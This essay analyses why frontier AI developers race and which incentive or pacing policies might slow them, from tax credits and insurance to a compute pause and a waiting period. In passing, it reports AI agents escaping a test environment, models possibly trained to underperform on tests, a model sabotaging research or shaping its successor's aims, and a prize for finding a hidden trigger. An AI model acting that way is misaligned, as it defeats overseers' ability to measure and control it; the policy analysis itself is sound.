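# Can incentive policies slow frontier AI developers, and what if the slowest and safest wins?

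## Why AI developers race, and what it would mean for the slowest and safest to win

Frontier AI developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete to have the best model and to have it early, and some of their leaders say the speed is dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for "pacing", in which companies slow the rate at which they make models more capable.

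An incentive policy would change what a developer gains or loses by being fast, so that caution is in its interest. The usual objection is that competition defeats any such policy, because developers who slow down lose to those who don't. This objection is stronger the more a developer's reward depends on arriving first.

### What arriving first is worth

*Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) listed the rewards as money, prestige and market power. The money at stake has grown since. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, and Goldman Sachs expected more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years. Developers have to make a profit on that money. Investors also react quickly to talk of restraint. AI stocks fell in the week after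 Amodei's essay, according to *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin), although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay the company's listing.

Part of the advantage comes from customers who stay. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many developers' models, found that people build their software and data around the first model that does a hard job for them. Switching then takes effort. A developer can win these customers only while its model is considered one of the best, so an equally good model released months later may fail to win them.

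Chat assistants show a similar pattern. In the user survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 56.1% of ChatGPT's users had been with it for over 18 months. The 100 respondents who had started with ChatGPT gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.16, against 2.82 from the 39 who had tried another assistant first. The sample is small, and people who disliked their first assistant may have left, so the gap is weak evidence that being first makes users happier, though it is better evidence that early users are hard for rivals to win over.

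It is unclear how hard it is for customers to switch models. On OpenRouter between May and September 2025, closed models (those that only their developers control) handled about 80% of the text processed. They cost $1.86 per million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, while open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90% of their performance. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) treats this as a sign of switching costs. Some of the premium surely pays for the last tenth of performance, which gives developers a reason to be at the frontier and not just near it. Some customers do switch, though. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek.

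Being ahead may also help a developer get further ahead. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next AI. If so, the developer with the best model has the best tool for making a better one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to rivals unless it completes this loop of AI building better AI.

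All this may overstate the prize. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but did not change the balance of power, and which every developed country has today. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, this is a good argument against the idea that one country must win AI or lose everything. It gives companies less reason not to race, because a fortune like Edison's is the kind of prize they race for.

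### Who bears the danger

A developer keeps most of what it gains by being early but does not bear most of the harm it could cause. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (reported in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company that caused damage on that scale could lose everything it owns and still pay for only a small fraction of the damage. Others would bear the rest, including people who never used its products and rivals who were more careful.

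Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, names the two forces at work. The contest is the part of a developer's reward that depends on arriving before its rivals. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from its speed that falls on others, so the developer doesn't take it into account. These are separate problems, because a company with no rivals would face no contest but could still endanger everyone else.

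The economist Wioletta Dziuda explained in an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) why firms might keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

In a race to the bottom, rivals cut safety or caution because each fears losing to the others. This is an old worry in the field, and Conn wrote about a principle that AI teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The opposite is a race to the top, in which rivals compete to be safer because customers, staff, investors or governments reward it. Amodei describes this as Anthropic's strategy from the beginning, and now thinks it needs pacing as well.

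### Development and deployment

Development means making a model more capable, and deployment means giving outsiders access to it. With most products the gap hardly matters, since a car that nobody can buy does nothing. A frontier model goes to work before any customer sees it. Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's own development, and the company reported that an early version made them four times as productive on average, according to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

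Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe such in-house use as "upstream" of public releases because it shapes which models come out later, and when. It can also be riskier, since companies often run in-house versions that comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training runs. Yet legal duties apply mainly when a product enters the market. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, the government could enforce the rules only once a company had released a system to outsiders.

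Suppose a government delays the release of a finished model by four months but does not restrict the developer's research. The developer can still use the model internally to write code and run experiments for its successor, and it can use the computing power that would have served customers for research. By the time the model comes out, the successor is four months further along. The developer does lose four months of sales, so long or repeated delays could slow it by leaving it less money for chips.

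A delay that affects every developer equally also leaves each one's odds of winning unchanged. In Gan's model, those odds depend only on the gaps between arrival dates, and moving every date by four months doesn't change the gaps.

Withholding a model still keeps a dangerous tool from criminals and gives others time to prepare, which matters for a model like Mythos that can find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. But it does little about dangers that arise inside the company. When OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026, one of the two models involved was an unreleased research system more capable than anything OpenAI was selling, as Fortune (2026) reported. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* starts from the growing gap between what companies use and what the public can see, and advises against holding back releases unless development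 and in-house use slow down too.

AI development can slow while deployment grows. For example, the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, policy should reward companies for shifting resources from that research to other uses, such as running existing models for users.

### A race between two developers

A small example shows how competition can push two developers into a race that neither wants. The numbers are illustrative. The two compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. A disaster destroys the prize for both, so a developer's expected payoff is 100 times its chance of winning times the chance that no disaster happens.

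| Choices | Chance of disaster | Chance of winning | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 10% | 50% each | 45 each |
| Both fast | 40% | 50% each | 30 each |
| One fast, one careful | 25% | 90% fast, 10% careful | 67.5 fast, 7.5 careful |

If a developer's rival is careful, the developer gets 45 by being careful and 67.5 by being fast. If the rival is fast, the developer gets 7.5 by being careful and 30 by being fast. Being fast is better by 22.5 either way, so the developer goes fast. Its rival reasons the same way, and each gets 30. If both had been careful, each would have gotten 45, with a quarter of the danger.

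Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and both Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* and Martin apply the term to the AI companies. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, more than a thousand of the companies' employees said that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone.

Now suppose speed doesn't affect who wins the prize. Each developer wins half the time, and the chances of disaster stay as they were. When one is fast and the other careful, each gets 100 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5. Against a careful rival, a developer gets 45 by being careful and 37.5 by being fast. Against a fast rival, it gets 37.5 by being careful and 30 by being fast. Being careful is now better by 7.5 whatever the rival does, because being fast no longer takes any of the rival's chance of winning. This holds even if neither developer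 has become more public-spirited.

That result is fragile because the hazard externality remains. A developer that switches from careful to fast loses 7.5 and makes its rival lose 7.5, but it ignores the rival's loss. Suppose that being fast also brings in 10 from early sales, which the developer keeps even if disaster follows. A fast developer then gets 47.5 against a careful rival and 40 against a fast one, while a careful developer gets 45 and 37.5. Both go fast again and get 40 each, less than the 45 they would have got if both had been careful. These sums exclude the harm to everyone outside the two companies.

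A developer that thinks there is no danger has no reason to be careful, even when speed earns no prize, and even a little early revenue will make it choose speed. The example assumes that both developers agree on the odds of disaster, which real ones don't. It also gives them a single choice between two settings, whereas real companies adjust their pace month by month. Formal models of the race relax some of these assumptions.

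### Three meanings of "slowest and safest wins"

The phrase "slowest and safest wins" describes a race with different rewards from today's. It could mean any of three things, which would have different effects.

**Speed no longer affects who wins.** In this version of the example, each developer wins half the time regardless of speed. Slow developers get no bonus, but they are no longer at a disadvantage for arriving later. Something close to this could happen if customers could easily switch to a better model whenever one appeared, since a head start would then matter little. Even without the contest to win, early revenue and the hazard externality can still make developers hurry.

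**Safety earns a prize.** Customers, insurers or governments could pay more to developers that take more care. If the prize for speed remained, the careful developer in the example would need an extra payment of more than 22.5, whatever its rival did, for caution to be the better choice. But a rich developer might be both the safest and the first, and collect both prizes. The reward would then make the race safer without slowing it. The reward also depends on the payer being able to tell a safe developer from one that merely looks safe. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, partly addresses this problem.

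**Lateness itself earns a prize.** Here the developer that arrives after its rival has the better odds. If the odds in the example are reversed, so that the careful developer wins 90% of the time against a fast one, both will be careful. That works only because the example treats careful and slow as the same choice. In practice, a company could arrive late by waiting a year without doing any safety work. Two companies that each want to arrive after the other might also keep waiting for a long time, which would delay the technology's benefits.

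The payer of a prize for lateness must also choose which date to judge by. If the payer uses the public release date, a developer can finish its model early, use it in-house to build the next one, and still win the prize by releasing the first one late.

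## Proposals to reward caution, and how such rewards have worked in other industries

Most proposals to reward caution would pay AI developers for extra safety work. Hardly any would pay them to slow down, and a few would make careful developers faster. In 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* listed social, economic and legal incentives that could encourage developers to meet high safety standards. Newer proposals are specific enough to assess who would pay, for what, and whether the payment would change a developer's pace.

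Besides the contest and the hazard externality, Gan names discounting, a developer's preference for getting the same money sooner, as a third source of pressure to hurry. A reward can weaken one of these pressures, or leave them all in place and just make safety work cheaper.

| Reward | Who pays | What the payer measures | What changes for the developer | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for safety research | Taxpayers | Spending on safety research | Safety research costs less | None directly |
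| Tax credit for buyers of certified AI | Taxpayers | A model's safety certificate | Certified models sell better | May delay release until the certificate arrives |
| Safety prize | Governments or donors | A result, such as a new method | The winner gets extra income | None directly |
| Advance purchase commitment | Governments or donors | A product that meets a specification | A safety product has a guaranteed buyer | Depends on the product |
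| Preference in government contracts | Government agencies | Test results before release | Government sales depend on passing | May delay release, but not development |
| Cheaper insurance | The insurer, through lower premiums | The insurer's estimate of the risk | The developer pays for more of the danger it creates | Slower only if premiums rise with pace |
| Protection from lawsuits | Victims, who lose compensation | A safety plan, audit or certificate | The developer pays for less of the harm it causes | None, or faster |
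| Cheaper computing power | Governments or cloud companies | Which developers are careful | Safety and capability both cost less | Usually faster |

### Tax credits for safety research

Catalytic regulation, as the law professor Arbel (2026) calls it in *Catalytic Regulation*, rewards safety instead of punishing the lack of it. Part of the case for it is political. The US government has been hostile to rules that might slow American companies, and Arbel points out that tax credits and procurement incentives "neither impose compliance costs nor slow development". That makes them easier to pass, but it also means they can't be expected to slow developers down.

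The most detailed version, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), would give developers a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish the findings and maintain a public safety policy. The Treasury and the tax authority would run the scheme. The credit would cover eight areas of research, including data privacy and human-AI collaboration, so a developer could claim it for work that has little to do with preventing catastrophes.

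Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, uses the example of a fictional company with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying research. Haykel describes a quarter of that $40 million, or $10 million, as income the company need not pay tax on. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, that would save the company $2.1 million. A true credit, subtracted from the tax bill, would save it the full $10 million. A company running at a loss would get nothing from either unless it could receive the credit as cash or sell it, which Haykel suggests allowing.

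Arbel thinks sums like these can influence a company that spends billions, because the aim is to change how a developer divides its resources. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, and by Arbel's account the team got 1% to 2%. It seems plausible that a credit could sway a research director deciding whether safety research gets the next batch of chips. A credit wouldn't help much with the other failure that Americans for Responsible Innovation describes, in which OpenAI staff reportedly rushed the safety tests of the GPT-4o model to stay ahead of competitors, because those staff were short of time and a research credit wouldn't delay the launch.

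Capability research also gets tax breaks. According to the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, companies can again immediately deduct the full cost of domestic research and new equipment. They can also claim a general research credit, which SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts at 11.1% to 15.8% of spending above a benchmark. A safety credit would make safety research cheaper relative to capability research, but the tax system already subsidises both.

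The main practical objection is that companies could relabel capability research as safety research. The two overlap, and models often score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. Arbel replies that developers already have enough incentive to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. But a company wouldn't need an elaborate scheme to do the research it had planned anyway and report it as safety research. Arbel does propose audits, and the subsidy would depend heavily on them.

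In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel go further and propose taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers, so their plan is partly a penalty. They would also reward buyers. Arbel imagines a business choosing between two AI providers, only one of which comes with a 10% tax credit on every token. A certified developer could then win customers from a faster one. The credit would also influence foreign developers who want American customers, much as US tax breaks for efficient appliances led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products.

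### Prizes and purchase commitments

Unlike a tax credit, which pays for effort, a prize pays only for success. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney thinks prizes work best when the winner is hard to predict and a solution is easy to check. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered about $50,000 to people who could find a hidden trigger in a model. Delaney also considers a much larger prize, perhaps billions of dollars, for solving alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), judged by a panel of safety researchers. But Delaney doubts that anyone can specify in advance what a solution would look like, and prefers rewards for smaller steps.

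If the conditions for winning a prize are badly chosen, people will meet them without solving the problem. Prizes also discourage sharing, because a team that publishes a useful early result helps its competitors win. Several teams may then waste effort on the same intermediate steps. Delaney suggests smaller payments along the way for teams that share what they find.

*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse and Valet, 2024) proposes a series of prizes funded by the European Union. The first developer whose model reached a safety milestone, such as a given level of factual accuracy, would receive a fixed sum, and everyone could then compete for the next prize. Testers would try to make each model misbehave, because a fixed test is easy to game. For example, a developer whose model had to avoid certain keywords could remove the words and leave the harmful content.

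A model that never answers anything is perfectly safe, so the milestones would also require competitive performance. This is sensible, but it means the scheme partly pays for capability. It also adds a second race to the existing one, because only the first developer to reach a milestone gets paid. A race to make models safer is better than a race to make them more powerful, but it would still reward speed.

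Setting the reward is hard because developers have a reason to exaggerate how much they need. Rehse and Valet propose asking a random sample of developers for the lowest reward they would accept and the price they would pay for advanced chips. Each developer could then buy chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. A developer that exaggerated its needs would probably be matched with one that really needed a lot of computing power, and so face a high chip price. The method assumes that developers understand it and don't collude. These are strong assumptions when only a handful of companies could plausibly win.

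In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to buy a certain amount of a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a specification. Governments have used such promises to encourage vaccine development. Delaney's example for AI is a device that would restrict a data centre to inference, so that it could run existing models but not train new ones. This device would do more to slow development than anything else a reward might buy, because it could help governments check that companies were obeying a limit on computing use. But the commitment would only get the device built, and developers would still need a reason to install it.

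### Government contracts

Governments can also reward caution when they buy AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposed limiting federal contracts to developers whose models had passed a government-designed evaluation before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, would develop the evaluation methods. The policy would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the past year or had at least $500 million in annual AI revenue.

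This costs the government little, since it would be buying AI anyway. It is also harder to fake than a spending report, because the evaluators would test the model itself. But a developer loses nothing until it wants to sell, and can use the model internally in the meantime. The letter acknowledges part of this problem. It cites unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos as evidence that serious incidents can happen whether or not a company has released a model. It therefore also asks for incident reporting, and suggests that reviews might eventually cover automated AI research and high-impact internal use.

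Arbel proposes a larger bundle of rewards, an "AI Safety Charter", for developers that lead on safety. They would get priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. Several of these would save developers time, so the charter would, if anything, speed up the safest ones.

### Insurance and protection from lawsuits

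Insurance could address the hazard externality directly. A developer that had to insure against a catastrophe would pay for the risk in advance through its premiums, and the insurer could charge careful companies less.

Insurance can also make people careless, since someone else now pays for accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to prevent harm outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, make it bear part of any loss, or refuse coverage. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. Others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer, because the market does little to discourage those.

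Trout doesn't expect a suitable insurance market to appear by itself, and so proposes a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut. The law would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement by setting up an insurer just for itself.

One difficulty is the limit on insurers' capacity that Anthropic warned about in its prospectus. A policy that covers 1% of the damage gives a developer a reason to care about only that 1%. Compulsory insurance could still matter, because a company that insurers refused to cover could not operate. The insurer would then act more like a licensing authority than a source of discounts.

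The other difficulty is using insurance to slow development. Trout distinguishes how carefully someone acts from how much they do, as with a driver who can drive more cautiously or drive fewer miles. Insurers can reward forms of care such as better security or more testing. To slow development, they would have to charge more for faster progress, but nobody has the accident records needed to estimate how much danger moving a month faster adds.

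Some legislators have instead proposed protecting developers from lawsuits. The Illinois bill SB 3444, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, would have shielded developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of property damage. A developer would have needed a public safety plan and would have lost the protection only if it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The bill had no way to enforce the plan. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter liability bills, called this a very weak requirement in exchange for near-total protection. He seems right, because the bill would have rewarded developers for writing a document by letting them ignore more of the harm they might cause, worsening the hazard externality.

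Legal protection is easier to justify if developers have to earn it. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described a plan in which companies could volunteer for certification by independent experts and get some legal protection in return. An early version of California's SB 813 took this approach. According to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) described a later version with an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum.

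Neither survived. The law that California's governor signed in September 2026, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Audits are voluntary, and a developer that pays for one gets evidence it might use in court. The state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating expert auditors. Illinois instead requires audits, and in July 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the state's law as the only US AI law to do so.

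### When cheaper computing power makes AI safer

Governments and cloud companies could also give careful developers cheaper computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model to find out when this would help. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and a disaster hurts everyone in the race. Performance and safety depend on computing power as follows:

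performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds against causing a disaster, so a safety level of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 10% chance of disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is. α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The most important term is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more powerful.

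Jensen and colleagues found that when the developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that a developer with 9 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster quadruples its computing power for both safety and performance. If θ is 2, the extra danger from a more powerful system outweighs the extra safety work, so the odds fall to 4.5 to 1 and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to about 18%. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 12.7 to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to about 7%. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so it is unclear whether cheaper computing power would raise or lower the risk.

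Giving a discount on computing power to only one developer can raise or lower the risk of a disaster, depending on the size of the discount. A small discount can make a disaster more likely, since the developers are still competing closely and one of them now has more computing power to compete with. A very large discount makes a disaster very unlikely, because it effectively chooses the winner. The other developers fall so far behind that the favoured one no longer has to worry about them and can spend its cheap computing power on safety.

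This result assumes that the developer wants only to win. Jensen and colleagues note that it doesn't strictly hold if the developer also values more advanced AI for its own sake, or values getting it sooner. Real developers do, because better models bring in revenue even without a rival. A government would also have to put one company in charge of a very powerful technology and trust that company to use its lead for safety.

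In the model, giving a discount to the most careful developer is often a mistake. If the developers differ only in how much they expect to lose from a disaster, it can be better to subsidise the one that expects to lose less. That developer reacts more strongly to competition, cutting more corners when it falls behind and fewer when it gets ahead, while the more careful one would have behaved fairly well anyway. Favouring the careful developer works more reliably when the other thinks safety is trivially easy and when only the winner can cause a disaster. The researchers tested these claims numerically across many settings but did not prove them, so they are best treated as warnings about what a subsidy might do.

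It may be better to pay developers for the safety they achieve. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of follow-up work by the same three researchers, compares subsidies for safety research with subsidies that a developer gets only if an auditor certifies that its plans will meet a safety threshold. The conditional subsidy can produce considerably more safety per dollar, and so can a penalty for missing the threshold. Both kinds of subsidy and the penalty do better than giving developers computing power to use as they like. The condition applies to what a developer does after receiving the money, so a company can't qualify on its reputation and then start racing.

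### Rewards and penalties in a simulated race

Jensen and colleagues assume that developers calculate their best strategy. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) instead simulates a population of developers that copy whoever is doing well. Pairs of developers race toward a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the cost and move faster, at speed 1.5 in the main example, but an unsafe winner may have a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

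Without incentives, the outcome depends on the chance of that disaster. At a speed of 1.5, developers learn to be safe if the chance is above about 78%, because unsafe developers rarely benefit. Between about 33% and 78%, they would all be better off safe, but they learn to be unsafe because an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the prize. Below about 33%, being unsafe is better even for the group, because disasters are too rare to cancel the gain from faster progress.

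The researchers then let some safe developers punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it. Other safe developers could reward a safe rival by speeding it up, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slowed the developer that took it.

In the middle range, penalties usually reduced unsafe behaviour at least as much as rewards did. Rewards did better only when the giver sacrificed a lot and the recipient gained even more. Developers that gave rewards remained rare, since a safe developer could accept help from others and give none. Government-funded rewards would avoid that problem.

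Below 33%, strong penalties that took little to impose slowed useful work by pushing developers to be safe when the group would have gained more from speed. Rewards didn't have this effect. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that penalties may be better when the danger is clearly high.

The conclusion is much less reassuring for AI than it looks, because in the simulation a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it. That is how a 30% chance of disaster can count as low risk. If the disaster also hurt rivals and the public, being safe would be better for everyone even at a much lower chance of disaster, and penalties would needlessly slow useful work in fewer cases. The rewards also help the safest developer win by speeding it up so that it isn't the slowest.

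### What rewards did for drugs

Drug companies also compete to be first, and the United States has tried several ways of paying them to do research they would otherwise neglect. Arbel's model for an AI safety credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave tax credits for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of these drugs won approval in the following decades. The companies already had plenty of money, and Arbel argues that the law changed how they spent it. The comparison is encouraging, but the number of approvals doesn't show how many of those drugs would have been developed anyway. The law also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so we can't attribute the approvals to the tax credit alone.

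Paediatric exclusivity is closer to a reward for safety work. Since 1997, a company that runs the studies in children requested by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to get six more months without generic competition. The company gets the extension even if the drug turns out not to work in children, so it has no reason to hide a bad result. Jennifer Li and colleagues estimated the return for nine drugs in the medical journal JAMA in 2007. The median company gained about $134 million after paying for the studies, although one lost about $9 million and another gained about $508 million. The reward clearly got companies to do studies, but it was badly matched to its purpose because its value depended on how well a drug sold rather than how much children needed the research.

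Priority review vouchers have a weaker record. Since 2007, companies that win approval for a drug against certain neglected diseases have received a voucher for faster review of another drug, with a target of six months instead of ten. They can sell the voucher, and prices have ranged from about $67 million to $350 million. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the few studies of the vouchers had found little or no effect on drug development. Some vouchers rewarded work that companies had already done. In 2014 Knight Therapeutics received a voucher for miltefosine, a drug that other countries had used for years, and sold it for $125 million.

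This suggests that a reward can get companies to do a well-defined task, such as a study that a regulator has described in writing, but may do little to change what they choose to invent. Some AI safety work is well defined, such as a specified test by an outside evaluator, but solving alignment would require invention.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, which makes it almost worthless to its maker, but a frontier model is useful inside the company before release. Six more months of exclusive sales are valuable for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades, but a frontier model may be out of date in six months. None of these programmes rewarded a company for developing drugs more slowly, and the voucher's reward is a faster review.

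### What rewards did for cars, workplaces and nuclear power

The history of seat belts suggests that customers can reward safety, but a company can't count on it. Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 as part of a safety campaign that, Arbel recounts, gave the company no competitive edge. Three years later Volvo made the three-point belt standard and let other carmakers use the design. Volvo went on to build one of the world's best-known car brands on its reputation for safety, though its success had many causes besides seat belts.

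Car buyers have a direct interest in seat belts because seat belts protect them, but an AI subscriber gets little personal benefit when a developer takes a year longer to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. Customers may well pay for an AI that doesn't leak their data or invent facts, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against the dangers that make people want to slow AI down.

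Recognition can also be a reward. Arbel cites a US government programme that lets workplaces with good safety practices fly a special flag. Their injury rates are about 50% below their industries' averages, but much of that gap could exist because safer workplaces are more likely to join, so it is weak evidence that the flag improves safety. Arbel proposes a presidential safety medal for frontier developers and argues that prestige is hard to fake. A medal would cost very little, and researchers care about status, but companies are unlikely to give up a lead for one.

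Companies in the US nuclear industry police each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to spread safety norms, and Arbel notes that they did so before regulators had put those norms into law. Each company had a reason to care about the others' safety, since another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Trout sees a similar shared interest in AI. But American electricity companies faced less competition than AI developers do. Most had regional monopolies at the time, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to each other, and none was trying to build a reactor that would make all later ones unnecessary.

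### How large the rewards would have to be

In the earlier example of two developers, the careful one needed an extra payment of more than 22.5 on a prize of 100 before caution became the better choice. If the prize for leading is worth only $1 trillion, less than the valuations OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking, the payment would have to exceed $225 billion. That is 22,500 times Haykel's $10 million tax credit, more than 600 times the most expensive priority review voucher, and 225 times a billion-dollar safety prize.

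The example probably exaggerates how much speed matters, since it gives a fast developer a 90% chance of beating a careful one. But even if being fast added just 1% of the prize to a developer's expected earnings, the reward would have to exceed $10 billion for each developer, and the government might have to pay it again for every new generation of models.

Small rewards can still be worthwhile. A few million dollars may be enough to pay for a safety study, and society might get a lot of useful research for the money, but that amount probably wouldn't persuade a developer to give up its place in the race. Government contracts and compulsory insurance have more force than tax credits or prizes because a company that fails to qualify could lose a large part of its business.

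When the sums are this large, penalties also have the advantage of costing the government less if all the developers comply. It would have to pay out a promised $225 billion reward for caution, but with a penalty of the same size it would pay only for the inspectors. Developers might even welcome the penalty, according to the follow-up work to Jensen and colleagues, because each could then be careful without expecting its rivals to take advantage.

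## Proposals to limit the pace of every developer

A common rule sets one pace limit for every developer. A company that slows down under such a rule doesn't fall behind its rivals, because they have to slow down too.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed set of such rules in *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026, the week after the staff letter. The group offers four options, which it calls tentative: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, a waiting period before new models can do AI research, and a cap on risk. It would begin with the pause, the easiest to enforce, and then move to rules that need more preparation. Auditors would do most of the checking, with about as much access to a company's systems as its own employees have.

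### A temporary pause

A government could order every developer to stop improving its frontier models, including the ones it keeps in-house. It could do this by requiring developers to use their chips only for inference (running existing models) for outside customers and to leave the rest idle. Auditors would only need to check that nothing else was running. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose such a pause today with almost no preparation.

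Developers could keep selling their models during the pause, but none could train a better one. They could still prepare for the restart. The group's main worry is that developers would generate training data early and save it. Their human researchers could also keep making existing models cheaper to run. Some competition would therefore continue, as developers tried to be the most prepared when the pause ended, which is one reason to use a pause only as a stopgap.

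### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The next option lets training continue on a small scale. In the AI Futures Project's example, developers must use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for the research share, the fraction of computing power that goes into making models more capable. A developer with extra money could no longer use it to speed up simply by moving chips from customers to capabilities research.

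Auditors would check that the customers' share went to real outsiders. A developer could still cheat by having another company generate training data with its models and then buying the data back, or by training on records of its customers' use. The group therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce these rules if the penalties were sufficiently harsh.

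Companies can relabel capability research to meet the safety share, just as they can to claim a tax credit for safety research. The group would therefore make developers publish the results and nearly all the code. Auditors would only have to check that the work is public, without deciding whether it counts as safety research. A developer that used these chips for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. This seems more reliable than auditing a tax return, because cheating would be unprofitable even if nobody caught it.

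However, publication may lead researchers to keep the company's best models and methods out of their experiments to avoid leaking them, in which case they would learn less about the systems that matter. The group suggests starting at about 5%, allowing some redactions, and raising the share to 25% if the work produces safety progress without much capability progress.

The government would also measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the shares. Developers might respond by training models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could check for this by training a model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. They could also have AI reviewers search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

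### A waiting period for AI research

Another option is to delay a model's use in AI research rather than its release. Developers could use a model for this research only after a set time had passed since it finished training, and the AI Futures Project's best guess for that delay is nine months. A developer that finished a model in January could then sell it in February but couldn't use it for research until October.

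The rule reduces the advantage that a leading developer gets from having the best tool for building its next model. It also delays the point at which a model could sabotage the research or train its successor to share its aims. The rule has a large effect if AI is speeding up research dramatically and little effect otherwise, so people who doubt that AI will soon build better AI have less reason to oppose it.

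Auditors would have to examine what a model was doing to decide whether it was helping with AI research. If the rule made exceptions for safety research and testing, developers could describe other work as safety research or testing. The group would drop the exceptions if they proved too easy to abuse. Developers might also let a startup do research with their newest models and then obtain the results. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) found this gap in a Californian bill with a similar rule.

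In August the group recommended choosing either the minimum shares or the waiting period. By December, Lifland and colleagues were arguing on the group's blog that a limit on research computing power and a waiting period work well together. The limit slows developers immediately, while the waiting period has more effect later, when AI does most of the research.

### A cap on risk

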